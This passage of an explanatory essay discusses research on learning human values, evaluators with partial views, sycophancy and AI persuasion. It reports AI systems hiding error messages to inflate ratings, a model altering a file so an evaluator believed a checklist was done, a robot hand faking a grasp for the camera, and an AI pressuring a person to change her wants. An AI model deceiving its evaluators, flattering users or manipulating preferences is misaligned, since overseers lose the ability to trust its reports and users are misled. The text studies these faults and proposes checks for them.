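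These are worst cases, and an AI that could rule out strange goals in advance might avoid many of them. It would have to be careful not to rule out the true goal too, because that mistake led the robots in Milli's simulations to ignore sensible orders. Skalse and Abate recommend that people examine an inferred goal before relying on it. That is good advice while an AI is young, but Yudkowsky's mature AI was supposed to work without such an inspection.

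In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) found a bias that an AI can't detect just by watching. Suppose a woman notices every success but remembers half of all failures as successes. Two methods that work 40 and 20 per cent of the time will seem to her to work 70 and 60 per cent of the time. She will choose between them exactly as an unbiased person would if they really did work that often. An AI that sees her choices but not the results can only guess whether she is biased. It would have a better chance of telling if it could find out for itself how well the methods work.

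Biechy and colleagues also devised a test for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount a method's failures more heavily the surer one is of the method. The AI makes a person's favourite method fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives it up, but a biased one explains the failures away and carries on. The test can miss a bias whose strength never changes. It also requires the AI to sabotage someone's work to understand her, so people would want to agree to it beforehand.

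### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers commonly train AI systems by having people rate what the systems do, but the raters often don't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5. A rater who sees no error message thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the installation worked, so she values the result at 7 on average. If she sees an error, she values it at −5. When an installation fails, the AI therefore gets a better rating by hiding the message.

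Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the AI makes its work look better than it is. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value to make a good impression, for instance by overwhelming the user with detailed logs to prove that everything went well. They proved that if an AI maximises how good its work looks to such an evaluator, and its behaviour isn't also the best possible, it will show at least one of these faults.

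In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) explored how a learner could correct for evaluators' mistakes by taking account of what they believed. Their example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes gave it good ratings when it was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. A simple learner concludes from these ratings that people want the hand in front of the ball, but a learner that knows the evaluators believed the ball was being held concludes that they want the hand to grasp it, and rewards that from then on.

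This is Yudkowsky's correction in mathematical form, and Lang and Forré also worked out when it succeeds. Suppose an evaluator cares whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it moves quickly. If every video convinces her that it did both or neither, and she rates these 10 and 0, the AI can't tell how many of the 10 points are for grasping and how many are for speed. If another video convinces her that the hand grasped the ball slowly, and she gives it 8, the AI can work out that grasping is worth 8 to her and speed 2. In general, the evaluator's beliefs about what happened have to vary enough for the AI to tell how much she values each thing.

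Lang and colleagues found that the ambiguity sometimes disappears, but that when it remains, it can be large enough to cause serious mistakes. The method also assumes that the AI already knows how the evaluator forms her beliefs and turns them into ratings. Given that knowledge, it can infer her values. The impossibility theorem rules out only learning both her values and that process from her ratings alone.

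### What language models already know about people

Language models may get much of the missing knowledge from their training. The text they learn from is full of people explaining what others wanted and where they went wrong, so a model can absorb people's normative assumptions without anyone spelling them out for it. It is very unlikely to conclude that a programmer is perfectly anti-rational, because hardly anyone describes people that way.

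Lang and Forré tentatively proposed using this knowledge. Large models seem to represent many concepts that people also use. If a person's concepts are simple combinations of a model's, the AI might interpret her ratings correctly even if nobody can list everything she cares about. They suggested experiments on this idea but had not tested it.

Recent evidence is mixed on how well models understand people's values. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on moral dilemmas could apply broad written principles to new cases, but not reliably when it alone judged its answers. In persuasion experiments in 2026, people rated AI as more empathetic than professional fundraisers. These ratings show that models can make people feel understood, but they don't measure whether the models understand them.

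In a harder test, researchers could ask a model what someone who is mistaken about a fact will want after she learns the truth, then tell her and see whether the model was right. They would need cases in which her reaction isn't obvious. For example, she might still dislike a new method of treating the dead after learning that it works.

Even a model that did well might only have learned to call something a mistake when most writers do. That would be a good start for an AI meant to help with everyday requests. It would be less useful for spotting a prejudice that most writers share, or for working out coherent extrapolated volition, which depends on what people would want after learning things nobody yet knows.

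### The case for not modelling people

An AI that understands people's mistakes also knows which mistakes it could exploit. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that researchers should put more effort into AI that doesn't model people at all.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an AI to design a city's transport system. People test it on invented cities, and its plans look sensible and come with persuasive arguments. How far they should trust the plans depends on what the AI knows. Suppose half its plans are good, and inspectors approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the AI knows only about transport, perhaps 10 per cent of the bad plans will get past the inspectors by chance, so an approved plan has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If the AI also knows what impresses inspectors,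 and has learned to aim for that, perhaps 80 per cent of the bad plans will get through, and an approved plan has only a 53 per cent chance of being good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a good mark means less if the student has studied past papers instead of the subject.

They also worry about bugs. A mistyped minus sign in a puzzle-solving AI would make it bad at puzzles, but the same mistake in an AI that knows exactly what people value could make it pursue whatever they most hate. An AI that inferred the reverse of someone's goal, as the impossibility theorem allows, could do the same without any typing error. Others could also threaten an AI that cares about people's values by threatening those people.

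Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that avoiding human models would be difficult. A transport system is for people, so even a description of the task of designing one contains information about them. It is also hard to see how an AI that knows nothing of people's wishes could make a vague request precise. They thought designers should decide early whether to use human models, because a model of people is worth having only if it is very good. They noted that an AI trained on human writing is much more likely to develop such a model than one trained in an artificial world. Developers of language models have since trained them extensively on human writing, so the advice now applies mainly to narrower systems, including any that people might use to check a language model's work.

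### Pleasing and persuading

One danger is that an AI will tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Biechy and colleagues describe language models that win approval by repeating a user's assumptions, and explain why this is worse for someone with confirmation bias. They proved that such a person, choosing repeatedly between options, can settle on an inferior one and never switch, whereas an unbiased person would make fewer and fewer mistakes as she learned. A sycophantic AI removes the disagreement that might have changed the biased person's mind. If it then treats her settled opinion as evidence of what she values, it will learn her mistake.

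Lang and Forré cite experiments from 2024 in which language models misled their evaluators. One model altered a file so that a simulated evaluator would believe the model had completed a checklist. Other models led people who were short of time or expertise to think the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

An AI may also gain by changing what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann give a mild example, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. Suppose an AI expects to achieve a value of 10 for a woman if it leaves her alone. It could instead pressure her into pursuing something very easy to provide. It thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she truly wants whatever she pursues under pressure, in which case it will achieve 100. Otherwise it will achieve 8. The expected value of pressuring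 her is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, so the AI does it, although it is 95 per cent sure that she would be worse off.

There is now good evidence that AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of the conversations, an AI or a human tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

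The AI doesn't seem to have won by understanding its listeners better. It wrote much longer messages almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims a speaker made predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell when a speaker was making things up. Most of the effect also wore off. Among people questioned again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

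These were strangers discussing politics, and programmers judging an AI they had built would know more and have more reason to be suspicious. But the results weaken the case for avoiding human models as a protection against persuasion, since an AI could apparently overwhelm people with claims without knowing much about them. The results also suggest that when an AI argues for a plan or for more trust, its overseers could take the easy precaution of limiting how much and how fast it writes, and checking its claims before deciding.

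### Why ignorance of people is no protection

An AI can also mislead people without modelling them. The robot hand in front of the ball presumably had no model of its evaluators, but training rewarded whatever looked right on video, and a false impression was easier to produce than a firm grip. Kumar and Garrabrant recognised that if people keep rejecting designs that look wrong and adjusting the AI until its designs look right, they may end up selecting designs that fool them. They expected the pressure towards deception to be weaker than in an AI that models people, which seems reasonable for a few rounds of adjustment but less so for training with millions of ratings.

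An AI that doesn't model its evaluators' beliefs can't notice that it has misled them. Both the transparency Yudkowsky wanted and the repair Lang and Forré propose depend on such a model. This is a strong argument against the idea that ignorance makes an AI safer, at least for an AI that learns from human approval.

Whether this knowledge is safe depends largely on what training rewards. If training rewards the evaluator's approval, a better model of her helps the AI win approval it doesn't deserve, but the same model helps the AI avoid this if training rewards what she would have approved of had she seen everything. Developers can check which they are rewarding by asking evaluators to rate a sample of the work again, this time from another camera angle or with the hidden messages restored. If the second rating is lower, the AI has probably been winning approval through appearances. The check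 works as long as somebody can still see what happened.
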